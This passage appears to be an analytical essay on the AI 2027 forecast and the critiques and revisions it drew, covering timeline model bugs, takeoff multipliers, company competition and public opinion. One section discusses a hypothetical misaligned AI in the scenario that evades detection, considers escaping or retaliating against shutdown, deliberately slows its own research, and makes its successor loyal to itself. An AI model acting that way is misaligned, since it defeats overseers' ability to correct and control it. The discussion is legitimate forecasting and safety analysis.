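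One objection was that the superexponential curve barely depends on its starting point. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still produced a superhuman coder within about a decade, with the forecast peaking in 2026. As the last row of the table of doublings above shows, starting 60 billion times lower adds 36 doublings but only eight months in the superexponential case, because the infinite series of doublings takes 45 months in total.

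AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* gave the team's full answer late in 2025. The team argues that if growth is superexponential, the length of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. A system with a nanosecond horizon should have a much longer first doubling, so lowering the starting horizon without changing D mixes two different curves. This is a good answer, because by the same arithmetic an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would have a first doubling of about sixteen years and would need well over a century to reach 15 minutes, which removes the paradox. But it also shows how much the model depends on D and the shrink rate, since the horizon becomes infinite after D divided by the shrink rate. If D were seven months, as in METR's long-run trend, that would take 70 months instead of 45, and if each doubling took only 5% less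 time than the last, it would take 90.

Titotal was especially surprised that the April model included no uncertainty in the 10% by which each doubling time shrinks. Lifland's revision added some, which moved his medians by only a month. The omission was a real fault, but it had little effect on the median, at least as long as the curve stayed superexponential.

### Running the model backwards

Titotal also ran the model backward to check it against the past. It implied that help from AI alone had made AI research 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate in the supplement was 3% to 30%. With research slowed accordingly in earlier years, the superexponential curve fit METR's past measurements badly, and titotal saw no reason to give such a curve 40% of the probability.

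The cause was a bug. Lifland had meant the speed-up from AI, the part of the multiplier above 1, to grow exponentially, but the code applied exponential growth to the whole multiplier. If the multiplier is 1.1 now and 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives, the speed-up grows from 0.1 to 7.5 and should be 0.87 halfway there, for a multiplier of 1.87. The code produced 3.06 instead. Since algorithms count for half of progress, the program put progress at the halfway point at about twice the 2024 pace instead of the intended 1.4 times. For past dates, the same mistake pushed the multiplier below 1, as if AI had once slowed researchers down.

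Fixing the bug alone delayed Lifland's median for the first method by nine months. It also made the superexponential curve match METR's past data much better and the exponential curve fit the three earliest points worse. The AI Futures Project attributed the good fit largely to luck, because nobody had checked it before publication. Lifland said the bug was simple and he should have caught it. A stranger ran this check months after AI 2027 came out, although more than a hundred people had given feedback on it beforehand.

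### Is there a reason to expect acceleration?

Much of the dispute was about whether horizons should grow superexponentially even without AI's help. The supplement gave four reasons to think so, but titotal thought none of them justified this particular curve. One was that companies had been releasing systems sooner after training them. Titotal pointed out that this would make recent progress look faster than it was, and Lifland withdrew the argument. Another was the faster doubling METR had measured since 2024, which could just as well be a one-off gain from new training methods or a new steady rate. The AI Futures Project now agrees that this evidence is weak.

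That leaves two arguments from first principles, and the team's reply develops both. The first is that an AI much better than people at everything would beat them at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, as METR's researchers have said. If the horizon starts at 15 minutes and becomes infinite after a finite amount of progress, it must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Titotal found infinite horizons unreasonable, and part of the disagreement was over definitions. If a task's length stands for its difficulty, an infinite horizon would require doing tasks of unlimited difficulty, which no system could do. The AI Futures Project counts only the time a person would take, so an infinite horizon means only that the AI can do whatever people can, however long it takes them.

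On that definition the argument mostly works, but it doesn't establish when the bend comes. Horizons could double steadily for decades and shoot up only at the end. The AI Futures Project admits that this is conceivable but thinks the bend would more likely appear earlier. A forecast for the next few years depends on that judgement.

The second argument is that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes more of the same planning, breaking down of problems and correcting of mistakes. Progress on one long task should therefore help with the others. Titotal doubted this, partly because AI learns from examples, and there are many more examples of short tasks than long ones. In a later exchange, titotal also pointed out that on the April settings the horizon would go from 1,000 to 10,000 working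 years in about five weeks, too little time for computing power, data or staff to change much. AI's contribution to research can't explain the jump either, because the model counts it separately. The reply doesn't explain what would cause such a jump, though by then a superhuman coder would already exist on either forecaster's middle estimate.

Lifland tested his intuition by guessing how much harder some jumps in task length were than others before he saw what the guesses implied. Comparing the jump from one hour to four hours with the jump from one week to four weeks implied that each doubling is 7% shorter than the last. Comparing the jump from one week to four weeks with the jump from one year to four years implied 30%. His intuition therefore favours a curve that bends gently at first and sharply later, which a single fixed rate can't produce. He looked for a better function of similar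 simplicity and didn't find one. He deserves credit for publishing this, but one forecaster's sense of how hard projects are is weak support for such an important number.

### Curves and graphs

Titotal's most general objection was that METR's 11 data points were too few to distinguish between these futures. Titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three parameters, and could barely tell the fits apart. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other a horizon of a few months. Titotal then sketched six similar scenarios, in which the superhuman coder arrived anywhere from within a year to never. In one, horizons kept doubling at METR's seven-month rate and met Jurkovic's requirement in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035.

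The AI Futures Project agreed with this part and said it would have fit on the project's own blog. The two sides draw different conclusions from it. In titotal's view, a forecast that picks one narrow set of curves needs strong evidence for that set, while the AI Futures Project thinks people should write down their best guess anyway and encourage others to write down different ones.

New measurements hadn't settled the matter by the end of 2025 either. OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes, which implies a doubling time of about seven months when measured from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February. The AI Futures Project also measured from 1 April, when its simulations start, and got about four months, which would match the faster trend. But it seems to have miscounted the interval as 3.2 months instead of about 4.2, and correcting this gives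 a doubling time of a little over five months.

Titotal found that the second method's simulation used the forecasters' own dates instead of the S-shaped curve fitted to RE-Bench scores. The AI Futures Project said the write-up gave those dates but should have explained them better, and basically agreed that the RE-Bench step had no point. It had built the method before METR published its time horizons and then ran out of time.

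Titotal's complaint about a graph did the most damage to the team's public claims. The AI 2027 website showed a curve rising through METR's measurements and reaching the superhuman coder in 2027, but the curve didn't come from the timelines model. Lifland had drawn it with a simpler formula, in which each doubling got 15% easier instead of 10%, and had chosen it to match the story's date for the superhuman coder. The graph also put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two oldest systems in METR's data.

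Late in 2025 the team found another bug in the code, which had applied the 15% to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm instead of each doubling of the horizon itself. This made the curve too high in 2025, but about right by early 2027. Hardly any of the model's simulated paths that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027 look like the published curve.

Alexander and Kokotajlo had both used this curve when new systems came out. Alexander was pleased that OpenAI's latest ones landed on the faster path they had predicted, while Kokotajlo said it was far too early to tell, but that the results were consistent with the forecast. The AI Futures Project apologised for the graph. It added that the mistake had understated its case, because the real model's typical path was lower in 2025 and the new systems would have been above it. It may be right about the direction of the error, but readers who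 saw new results fall on the curve took this as a sign that the model worked, when the model hadn't produced the curve.

### What the corrections changed

The AI Futures Project had offered a bounty for finding mistakes, and paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. After corrections for everything the two found and some smaller fixes by the team, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder under the first method moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team calls such revisions normal in a young field and still disagrees with most of the critique. It also kept the conclusion it cares about most, that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility.

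In April 2025 the first method put the superhuman coder 28 months away. The corrections nearly doubled that to 55 months. Still, 30% is a high probability for something so consequential, and readers who had concluded from AI 2027 only that this might happen soon had no reason to change their minds.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as Zvi and shares the team's worries about AI, went through the exchange in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. He thanked titotal for a serious critique, and accepted a good deal of it:

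- The model should have treated nearly all its inputs as uncertain, in both directions.
- It did break when started from nanoseconds. Acceleration shouldn't begin until an AI can do tasks of at least several minutes.
- The list of gaps was mostly guesswork, and he would have used it to inform his judgement instead of feeding it into the calculation.

He was less impressed by the complaint that the curve fit past data poorly. The acceleration it describes mostly hasn't happened yet, so he wouldn't expect the curve to match old data. He also thought titotal spent effort on details that didn't affect the answer, such as where RE-Bench scores would level off.

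Zvi thought that none of this refuted the basic findings, and that the criticism changed "only the price". He expected events to happen more slowly than AI 2027 forecast, but his picture of the future was otherwise much the same. The economist Tyler Cowen said the episode proved that forecasts like this need traditional peer review. Zvi replied that this was peer review, and that it was working. He has a point, since a bounty and a public argument turned up errors that a journal might well have missed. But the review came late, because titotal had been content to ignore the forecast until millions of people had seen a video about it.

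### Is a flawed model better than none?

Titotal's deepest objection was that the model had neither a strong theoretical basis nor a record of matching data. A physicist, titotal wrote, wants at least one of these before anyone uses a model to make decisions. Titotal declined to offer an alternative forecast, arguing that a precise date would only make people overconfident, and advised making plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty.

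The team replies that nobody can avoid having a view on when AGI will arrive. Lifland gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at the start and pays off over a whole career. If AGI arrives within a few years, law school may be a bad investment, so a student who ignores the question is in effect assuming that AGI is far off. People therefore have to rely on intuition, with or without a model, and the team argues that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". Extreme uncertainty doesn't settle much either, because it could mean an equal chance of AGI in each of the next thousand years or a fair chance that the AI companies are right to expect it soon, and these call for very different plans.

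This defence is sound but limited. Titotal could find the bug because Lifland and Jurkovic had published their code, whereas an intuitive forecast has no code to check. Correcting the bug also changed Lifland's numbers. But when a model's most important inputs are guesses, its output can restate those guesses with more apparent precision, and Lifland conceded during the exchange that he had probably tuned the model towards his existing beliefs to some extent. Zvi, who mostly sides with the team here, agrees that a model must be good enough to be useful, not just the least bad one available, and he thinks this one was.

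After the critique, Lifland and Jurkovic's supplement gained a disclaimer that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". The website's opening text had already called the scenario a best guess, but the timelines forecast should have included a warning like this from the start.

### The model of December 2025

On the last day of 2025 the team published a replacement, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It covers the whole path from present systems to superintelligence in a single simulation. It first forecasts the automated coder, the group's new name for full automation of coding, then the automation of research judgement, and then how fast AI improves after that. The new model puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, largely because it assumes AI speeds up research less before that point.

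In the new model, the time horizon grows with "effective compute" instead of calendar time. Effective compute is the computing power needed to match a system's performance using the training methods of a fixed year. It rises when companies use more chips or improve their methods, so faster research shortens the calendar time for each doubling of the time horizon without changing the increase in effective compute that the doubling requires.

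Several of titotal's objections no longer apply to the new model. The RE-Bench step is gone, and an optional allowance for the difference between tests and real work replaces the list of separate gaps. The simulation starts in 2012, so anyone can compare it with the past, and a web page lets readers change the inputs and see the results. The model also calculates AI's contribution to research from the labour and computing power that go into it, with diminishing returns, instead of drawing a smooth line between two guesses.

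The superexponential curve remains in nearly the same form. In the median setting, each doubling needs 8% less progress than the last, instead of the earlier 10%, so infinitely many doublings need 12.5 times as much progress as the first. The AI Futures Project also thinks it should have originally given this kind of growth more than a 45% chance. It added more conceptual arguments for the curve, but data are still scarce.

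METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found the new AI Futures model far too sensitive to one of its 33 parameters, the rate at which doublings of the time horizon get easier. Changing it alone could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative model has 8 parameters. METR also suspected that the time horizon is too loosely defined for anyone to pin the rate down, which is a serious criticism because METR invented the measure. It suggested relying more on direct estimates of how much AI already speeds up AI R&D, known as uplift.

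In August 2026 AI Futures Project made its timelines model depend less on the shape of one curve. The model now has three ways of estimating when the automated coder will arrive, one of which is an uplift model with only three parameters. Each author uses their own judgement to weight the three, so two authors can get different dates from the same model.

None of these versions addresses a doubt that an AI safety researcher raised in a comment on the team's reply to titotal. The researcher argued that today's systems may be unable to plan and work over long periods without at least one more basic breakthrough, and thought it more likely than not that superintelligence would need one. A trend in time horizons can't show when a breakthrough will come, and including one in the model would make the range of possible dates much wider and the next few years much less likely.

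## Assumptions about rapid self-improvement, firms and governments

The timelines forecast extends only to the superhuman coder, in March 2027. Superintelligence arrives that December. Most of the problems in AI 2027 happen because those nine months are so short. OpenBrain can't finish checking one system before the next exists, and officials react to outdated news.

The group calls this period the takeoff. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate its length in two steps. They guess how long people alone would need to get from each milestone to the next with a fixed stock of chips. Then they divide each time by the progress multiplier, which is how much AI speeds up research on algorithms. They assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

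| Milestone | What the AI can do | Progress multiplier | Years people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Median calendar time with AI help | Date in the race ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of a company's best engineer, faster and more cheaply | 5 | 4 (with a 15% chance of 0) | 0.3 years | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best human AI researcher, faster and more cheaply | 25 | 19 | 0.3 years | August 2027 |
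| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, far better than the best human | 250 | 95 | 0.16 years | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | Every cognitive task, far better than the best human | 2,000 | | | December 2027 |

People would need about 118 years for the whole distance, and AI covers it in less than one. The multiplier keeps rising between milestones. Suppose it grows from a to b by a constant percentage with each year's worth of human work. A gap that would take people T years then takes

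(T ÷ a) × (1 − a ÷ b) ÷ ln(b ÷ a)

calendar years. For the step from superhuman to superintelligent researcher, T is 19, a is 25 and b is 250, which gives 0.3 years, or a little under four months.

The ranges around these medians are very wide. The 80% interval for the last gap runs from 2.4 to a million human years. The forecast's median date for superintelligence is April 2028, with an interval from June 2027 to after 2100. That median is four months later than the date in the story because the authors kept adjusting the forecast after they had fixed the plot.

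### Where the multipliers come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make writing code about 100 times faster. Research also involves waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next, so they estimated separately how much faster coding would speed up research. A company could use all its chips on its most urgent project without leaving them idle while waiting for new code, which might make research 1.5 to 3 times faster. It could also run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times) and lose fewer runs to bugs (another 1.2 to 2). Multiplying these estimates with two smaller factors gave 5.8, and they settled on an overall research speedup of 5 times.

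The same method gave 417 for a superhuman researcher, which the forecasters thought was far too high, so they relied on surveys instead. One calculation starts with every researcher working thirty times faster. Each would have a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought, which they think would cut the gain from 30 to about 7. They multiply this by 3 for having thirty times as many workers and by 2.5 for making them all as good as the company's best. Then they subtract some because copies of one mind share its blind spots, and get 26. The other calculation starts with five current and former employees of AI companies, whose answers to a similar question averaged about 5. The forecasters double this because the question covered all AI progress, not just software, then multiply by 2.5 again and get 24.

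The forecasters were surprised that the two results agreed, but both calculations use the same figure of 2.5, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. That figure comes from asking eight friends who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the best. The penalty for scarce computing power comes mainly from a survey of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer the forecasters adjusted. They fairly describe these surveys as informal and "better than nothing".

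The human-only times are rougher still. The 19-year estimate assumes that ten years' worth of research will have gone into AI by the time it matches a typical researcher at a leading company, and that five more would bring it level with the best. That step would multiply the total by 1.5, from 10 to 15. AI 2027 defines a superintelligent researcher as ahead of the best human by twice the distance between typical and best, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, to about 34, which is 19 years beyond 15. If the step from typical to best took ten years instead of five, the estimate would be 60 years.

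### Amdahl's law

Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, thinks that AI 2027 makes the best-researched case for short timelines, but he doesn't believe the multipliers. His objection, in Newman's *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), uses a rule from computer engineering. If a share p of a job goes s times faster and the rest goes at the old speed, the whole job goes

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

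times faster. However large s becomes, the result can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − p). In the comments under his post, Newman imagined AI research as 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. Suppose AI is far better than people at 190 of them and no better at the other ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times faster. A multiplier of 2,000 would require AI to speed up all but 0.05% of the work.

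A cap like this matters less than one might expect. The table uses the forecast's middle values but limits the multiplier to the cap.

| Share of the work that AI can't speed up | Highest possible multiplier | Time from superhuman coder to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | No cap | 9 months |
| 1% | 100 | About 19 months |
| 4% | 25 | About 5 years |
| 20% | 5 | About 24 years |

If 1% of the work resists automation, as in Newman's argument, the takeoff would take roughly twice as long, which would still be extremely fast. His argument seriously weakens the forecast only if that share is several per cent.

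The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained suggested that limited access to data might hold back rapid self-improvement. Some of the data that AI needs to be superhuman in a specialised field belongs to particular companies or exists only in the heads of top researchers, and the owners would know its value and ration it. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI-generated data to ease this kind of shortage.

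Their general answer to Amdahl's law was that an AI that chose much better experiments could more than double the pace of research even if it ran them no faster. Newman replied that research has many more parts than choosing and running experiments, and that brilliance at one doesn't make up for all the others.

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gave a better reply. In the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, he pointed out that the milestones already account for bottlenecks. A superhuman AI researcher has to outperform the best people at every part of the job, including the parts that would otherwise limit progress, so no part continues at the old speed. He compared this to pure mathematics, which needs hardly any computing power. If someone made a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians and ran them a thousand times faster,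 he would expect mathematics to advance more than a thousand times faster.

Newman accepted Greenblatt's reply and, in a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* (2025), withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI reached each milestone. But if a superhuman researcher must be at least competitive with people at nearly everything, as Greenblatt thinks it probably must, then building the first one is harder than its name suggests, and companies have to do it without its help. Newman said he might raise his estimate of how long the early milestones would take.

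Newman still doubted progress on messy tasks that are hard to check, and he wanted someone to list everything that goes into making a new model. Lifland had spent some time on such a list while writing the scenario but hadn't found it very useful, because he thinks the key skill is research taste, meaning good judgement about which experiments to run and what their results mean. He thinks this taste carries over from one area to another. He admitted that the supplement didn't properly justify the similar assumption that an AI superb at AI research would soon be superb at everything else, and said the authors hadn't got around to it. They should have made time for it, because that assumption covers the last step to superintelligence.

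### Computing power for experiments

Greenblatt thought Newman had missed the strongest argument against the forecast, which is that thinking faster doesn't give a company more chips to test its ideas on. The question is then how much more an AI with excellent research taste could learn from the same experiments. Greenblatt guesses that the best employee of an AI company uses computing power ten times better than the typical one. An AI that beat the best employee by that factor twice over would be 100 times better. Kokotajlo and Lifland make the same extrapolation from their survey, which found a 3.25-fold difference in taste, and get only about 10 times. Both estimates assume that skill keeps rising past the best human at the rate it rises among humans, which no human data can show.

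The disagreement is about a number usually written r. Each time the total amount of research doubles, the value of the AI's own research labour doubles r times. Improvement speeds up on its own if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimate for r was 4. Tom Davidson, whose earlier model of takeoff they built on, put it at 2 in 2022 and later lowered it to 1.2. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that r is near or below 1 after accounting for experiments and data, and that even if it started higher, it would soon fall.

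Davidson and AI 2027 differ partly over what counts as an improvement. Davidson mostly measures how much less computing power new methods need to match an old result. Kokotajlo and Lifland want to count results that old methods could never have reached with any amount of computing power. Their example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who wouldn't match the best chess programs even if he studied for billions of years. They're right that measuring only savings in computing power misses such gains, but nobody has a good way to measure them, so this part of their estimate is mostly judgement.

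The group's replacement model addresses the same question with two numbers that outsiders might someday measure. Lifland explained them in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on an AI safety podcast. M is how much an AI's research improves when its software becomes ten times more efficient, and β is how much more research the company then needs for the next tenfold gain. Takeoff accelerates by itself if M is greater than β. The group estimates β from the history of AI since about 2012, and M from surveys and from how quickly AI has passed through the human range in other fields. Better coding alone isn't enough. Lifland recalls that in the model, even unlimited coding labour speeds up research only about fifteenfold.

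He also said that nobody had publicly studied how fast AI's research taste improves, which he considers the most important input for a fast takeoff. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, said METR could no longer properly measure how much AI helps researchers overall, because hardly anyone would agree to work without it. Their reluctance suggests that AI does help them, but it doesn't show that the help compounds.

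By then Lifland's median for the time from automated coding to superintelligence was two years, and he gave a one-in-five chance that it would take more than about ten. His estimate starts from a slightly different milestone, because the automated coder is easier to achieve than the superhuman coder used in 2025. The scenario's nine months are well within his range but shorter than his median.

### One leading company with secret models

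In the scenario, OpenBrain stays months ahead of its American rivals and keeps its best systems in-house. The plot depends on both assumptions, because a clear lead lets a single committee decide what happens, and secrecy means the public and most of the government only ever see the previous generation of models.

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), broadly shares the group's fears but thinks this part is wrong. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), which gives his own views rather than the institute's, he points out that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are very close to one another and that knowledge leaks between them as researchers change jobs, talk at parties and publish results. He expected rivals to be less than two months behind the leader in January 2027.

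Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that most industries have a technological leader, and that takeoff would be so fast that a small lead in time would become a large lead in ability. In the scenario, OpenBrain's AI speeds up its algorithmic research by a factor of 50 in September 2027, so two months of that research equal more than eight years of unaided work. This is a good answer if the multipliers are right, but it makes the assumption about firms depend on the assumption about takeoff.

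Lifland has since largely abandoned the assumption that one company would keep a clear lead. He told AXRP that when the group began writing in early 2024, OpenAI seemed to be ahead, and the simplest forecast was that it would stay there. The group saw the race tightening before publication but didn't revise the scenario, because such a large change would have affected every later scene. He now expects a close race and thinks the group could have foreseen it, since OpenAI's early lead came mostly from using more computing power, and its rivals were catching up on that.

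In a close race between companies, the gap between public and secret models would probably be smaller, and no single company would be as likely to end up with all the power. But the companies would be racing each other as well as China, and they don't trust one another. Lifland also thinks the government might choose a favourite, which could be enough to crush the others even if their systems were nearly as good.

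Harms doubts the secrecy because companies release models to attract staff and investors, and people love to talk about their successes. The policy writer Anton Leicht thinks AI progress regulates itself. As AI becomes more important, nimble start-ups turn into corporate service providers, customers use up the computing power that research needs, and the public pushes back. He argues that a company can't avoid this by keeping its models to itself, because investors and governments will support ever larger bills only if they see the technology working in the world.

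The group agreed that these effects are real, but thought private demonstrations would satisfy investors for the one year the takeoff lasts. It gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that had reached a $30 billion valuation without making a product. That reply is plausible for one year, much less so for two, and hardly at all for ten, so Lifland's slower estimates strengthen Leicht's argument.

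### China, Washington and bad luck

In AI 2027, China falls behind, realises it, nationalises its AI research and steals Agent-2. Many readers, including the host of AI Explained, told the authors that the scenario underrated China's chances of matching or overtaking the United States. Harms thinks China's leaders don't feel that they are falling behind and are comfortable as fast followers. He expects Chinese spies to target algorithms, and doubts that the government would expose valuable spies to steal a model's weights when a similar model might be free to download a few months later. If China did centralise its research, he could imagine it matching or even overtaking the United States by August 2027, despite having far fewer chips.

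Harms doesn't think the theft itself matters much, since news of a Chinese national project would frighten Washington just as well. China's exact position matters more in the slowdown ending, where the United States uses its lead of a few months for safety research. He expects that if the countries are level, whichever side stops will fall behind.

Harms also thinks President Trump is too unpredictable to behave as he does in the story, where he mostly listens to his advisers and avoids harming the industry. The group cited the administration's April 2025 decision to stop Nvidia selling its H20 chip to China as evidence that it sometimes takes good advice on AI. The administration reversed that decision within a few months, which weakens the example.

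The story also has unusually few disruptions. A blogger called Yitzi wrote an alternative in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the takeoff into the next decade. The group replied that if three shocks each have a 30% chance, a story made up of the most likely events would include none of them. But if the shocks are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Kokotajlo and colleagues were open about this, and it's one reason their median dates were later than the story's.

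Smaller shocks, such as tariffs, would matter less. The analyst Azeem Azhar calculated that Trump's tariffs could add 15–17% to the cost of an advanced AI datacentre. The computing power used for the largest models was growing about fourfold a year, so by that measure a 17% setback would cancel less than two months of growth. The group allowed for a delay of perhaps a few months.

### Would Agent-4 let itself be caught?

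The assumption that Agent-4 is misaligned is supported by much less analysis than the takeoff. Lifland told AXRP that the team worked out the AI's goals at a whiteboard, and that misalignment was simply the team's median view when it began. He said he was generally confused about how likely alignment is to succeed. The scenario needed specific goals, and any choice would have been unlikely to be right. The group's best single guess, with a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, was that the AI would come to value power and resources for their own sake.

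Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, asked why Agent-4 does nothing in the slowdown ending while the committee locks the memory that its copies share. Agent-4 knows the techniques that OpenBrain uses to detect misalignment, and it may be able to read the company's internal messages because it helps defend the network, so it should see that it is about to be exposed.

Kokotajlo had thought of this before publication and kept the story as it was. He gave several reasons:

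- Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but poor at corporate politics.
- The committee might make its decision out of Agent-4's sight and act before it could respond.
- Trying to escape or hack the datacentres earlier would have been very risky.
- If Agent-4 is good enough at politics to save itself, the result is the race ending, so the objection counts only against the slowdown ending.

The last reason is the strongest, but in giving it Kokotajlo concedes a lot, because his argument implies that the more capable Agent-4 is, the less likely it is to lose the vote.

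Harms goes further. He thinks Agent-4 will have read the AI 2027 website, and will escape or prepare some retaliation against being switched off. In answer to the scenario's question of why a misaligned AI would bother to leave its datacentre, he points to the slowdown ending. Lifland argues that the AI would do better to stay. The leading companies own most of the world's AI chips, so an escaped AI would soon fall behind the ones still inside, and people would unite against it if they noticed it. An AI that stays can wait until the company, and then the government, relies on its advice. This argument is fairly convincing for an AI that expects to remain trusted, but not for one that expects to be exposed soon.

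In the scenario, Agent-4 makes Agent-5 loyal, although human researchers failed to do the same with Agent-4. Lifland attributes this mainly to Agent-4 putting in far more effort, perhaps a thousand times as much high-quality thought. Agent-4 also deliberately slows its other research to gain time, and passing on goals it already has may be easier than giving an AI new ones.

The authors tried to write a slowdown ending that would still work if alignment took much longer than two or three months, but Lifland said they couldn't make the international politics believable. They were also unsure of the race ending, in which a misaligned AI kills everyone. Lifland now thinks that even if everything before the deaths happened, the chance of the AI killing everyone would be under half, because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources. He recalls that many of the authors put it close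 to half when they wrote the ending.

### How much the public notices

In AI 2027, ordinary people have little influence on the outcome. Kokotajlo and colleagues defended a forecast that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in a 2027 Gallup poll. The host of AI Explained thought 4% was too low for a world with AI systems that can hack on their own.

The group gave two reasons. The scariest abilities would stay secret, and even problems that worry many people rarely score high on the Gallup question. Climate change had just scored 1%, and the group doubted that hacking AIs would worry people more than four times as much. The Gallup reason is a good one. The secrecy reason depends on OpenBrain keeping a wide gap between its private and public models, which Lifland no longer expects. It also fits awkwardly with Scott Alexander's view, in Astral Codex Ten's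 *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, that hacking will be the first AI skill to frighten people.

In the published scenario, 20% of Americans name AI as the most important problem by October 2027, after the whistleblower's leak. The 4% figure could also be right if it describes the months before the leak, but then the forecast, which nobody can score until 2027, depends heavily on when the leak happens.

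Harms thinks the group made the opposite mistake. He expects most people to find clever excuses for ignoring AI even after seeing very advanced models, and he reads the 20% as a sign that the vast majority still don't take AI seriously. He also expects AI companies to be popular, partly because many people will come to see an AI as a friend or partner. The group replied that OpenAI's net approval was already −24 and would fall further as people lost their jobs.

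### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagree with the whole picture in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published less than two weeks after AI 2027. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They also distinguish between better methods, useful products built on those methods, and the adoption of those products, which AI 2027 tends to treat as one. Each has its own limits. Factories, for example, needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control of capable AI by fairly ordinary means, such as auditing it, monitoring it and restricting what it may do, and they expect more and more human work to consist of this.

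Their argument about adoption is stronger against the later part of the story, in which robots transform the economy within about a year, than against the takeoff, which happens inside one company. OpenBrain wrote the software, owns the chips and employs the users, so it faces few of the obstacles that slow adoption at a hospital or a bank. The limits that matter for the takeoff are the ones Newman and Greenblatt argued about.

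The two sides compared their views in late 2025 in a joint article for the magazine *Asterisk*, "Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology". They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be one if someone built and deployed it soon. Much of their dispute is therefore about whether and when strong AGI will arrive. They also agreed that it might not arrive this decade, that nobody has solved alignment, and that AI shouldn't control critical systems or make important decisions. Both sides thought that an intelligence explosion hidden inside a company would be bad, and that governments should be watching for one.

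## The year in the title, later revisions and the score so far

The year in the title of AI 2027 was only its authors' most likely year for the arrival of strong AGI, and their median estimates were later.

### What the year meant

The year in the title was originally Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI. Lifland lists Kokotajlo's past forecasts in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The median fell to 2027 in December 2022 and was still 2027 in January 2024, when the group began its first draft. In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved it to 2028, mainly because Lifland and Jurkovic's work on the gaps between benchmark scores and real jobs had convinced him. The story was nearly finished by then, and its dates did not change.

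Alexander was open about this on launch day. He subtitled his Astral Codex Ten announcement "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated" and explained that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's mode, while the rest of the team had later medians. He suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four in five of the futures the team considered possible would be slower. Lifland was vaguer in 2026, telling AXRP that the group had tried to write what it thought most likely, and that one could debate "whether that means the median or the mode or whatever".

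Shocks like the ones in Yitzi's alternative story can push the two dates well apart. Suppose AGI arrives in 2027 unless one or more of three independent shocks delay it. A market crash would delay it by one year, public unrest by two, and a war over Taiwan by three. Each shock has a 30% chance, as in the group's reply to Yitzi, and the delays add up. The delay lengths are invented for this example.

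| Year AGI arrives | What happens first | Chance | Chance that AGI has arrived by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | No shocks | 34% | 34% |
| 2028 | Crash only | 15% | 49% |
| 2029 | Unrest only | 15% | 64% |
| 2030 | War only, or crash and unrest | 21% | 85% |
| 2031 | Crash and war | 6% | 91% |
| 2032 | Unrest and war | 6% | 97% |
| 2033 | All three | 3% | 100% |

In this example, 2027 is easily the most likely year, but the median is 2029. Someone with these beliefs could honestly set a story in 2027 and still think the odds were almost two to one against AGI arriving that year. Real forecasts have an even longer tail.

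At publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, a year later than the title, and Lifland's was 2031, four years later.

### Choosing the title

The group held a survey to pick the name. Kokotajlo ranked "What 2027 Looks Like", a reference to his 2021 post, first, "Crunchtime 2027" second and "What Superintelligence Looks Like" third. Earlier discussions had convinced him that the title should be short and include the year. He has since said that only his third choice would have been better than "AI 2027", and he used it as an unofficial subtitle when he posted the scenario on the forum LessWrong. The web address proposed for that title, superintelligence2027.com, also included the year.

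He said this in reply to a critic the team had interviewed early in the project. The critic thought the title attracted attention but would hurt the scenario's credibility once 2027 came, and hadn't told the team, expecting it to make no difference. Kokotajlo answered that the team would probably have changed the title.

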